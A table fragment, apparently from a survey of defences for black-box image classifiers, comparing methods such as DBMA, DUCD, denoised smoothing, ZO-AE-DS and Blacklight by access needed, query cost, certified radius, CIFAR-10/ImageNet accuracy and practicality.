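|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification loop, with copy | Hard labels, similar images | About 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | At most 1 | None | Not reported | Yes |
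| DBMA, with copy | Scores or hard labels | Millions | 1 | None | 82.6 → 73.8 (CIFAR-10) | Yes |
| DUCD, with copy | Scores or hard labels, similar images | 20 million (CIFAR-10), perhaps far fewer | 0 | $\ell_2$ radius, if recomputed | Not reported after smoothing | If the owner lets the copy answer users |
| Denoised smoothing with stand-ins | Hard labels, similar images, classifiers for the same task | 0 | 100 to 10,000 | $\ell_2$ radius | 56 to 69 after, at radii up to 0.75 (ImageNet) | Yes, at a high cost per image |
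| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | Hard labels, a diffusion network for similar images | 0 | 10,000 to 100,000 in the tests | $\ell_2$ radius | 95.2 → 83.8 (CIFAR-10, noise 0.25) | Yes, at a high cost per image |
| ZO-AE-DS | Scores, similar images | About 5.8 billion (CIFAR-10) | Many noisy versions, as for other smoothing | $\ell_2$ radius | 72.2 after (CIFAR-10) | Only if queries are almost free |
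| U-Net successor to ZO-AE-DS | Scores, perhaps internal features | About 5.8 to 11.5 billion (CIFAR-10) | Many noisy versions, as for other smoothing | $\ell_2$ radius | 79.9 after (CIFAR-10) | Only if queries are almost free |
| Blacklight | Sight of every incoming query | 0 | At most 1 | None | Unchanged for accepted images | Only if all traffic passes through the defender |
| Random noise | Control of incoming images | 0 | 1 | None | Falls as the noise increases | Yes |
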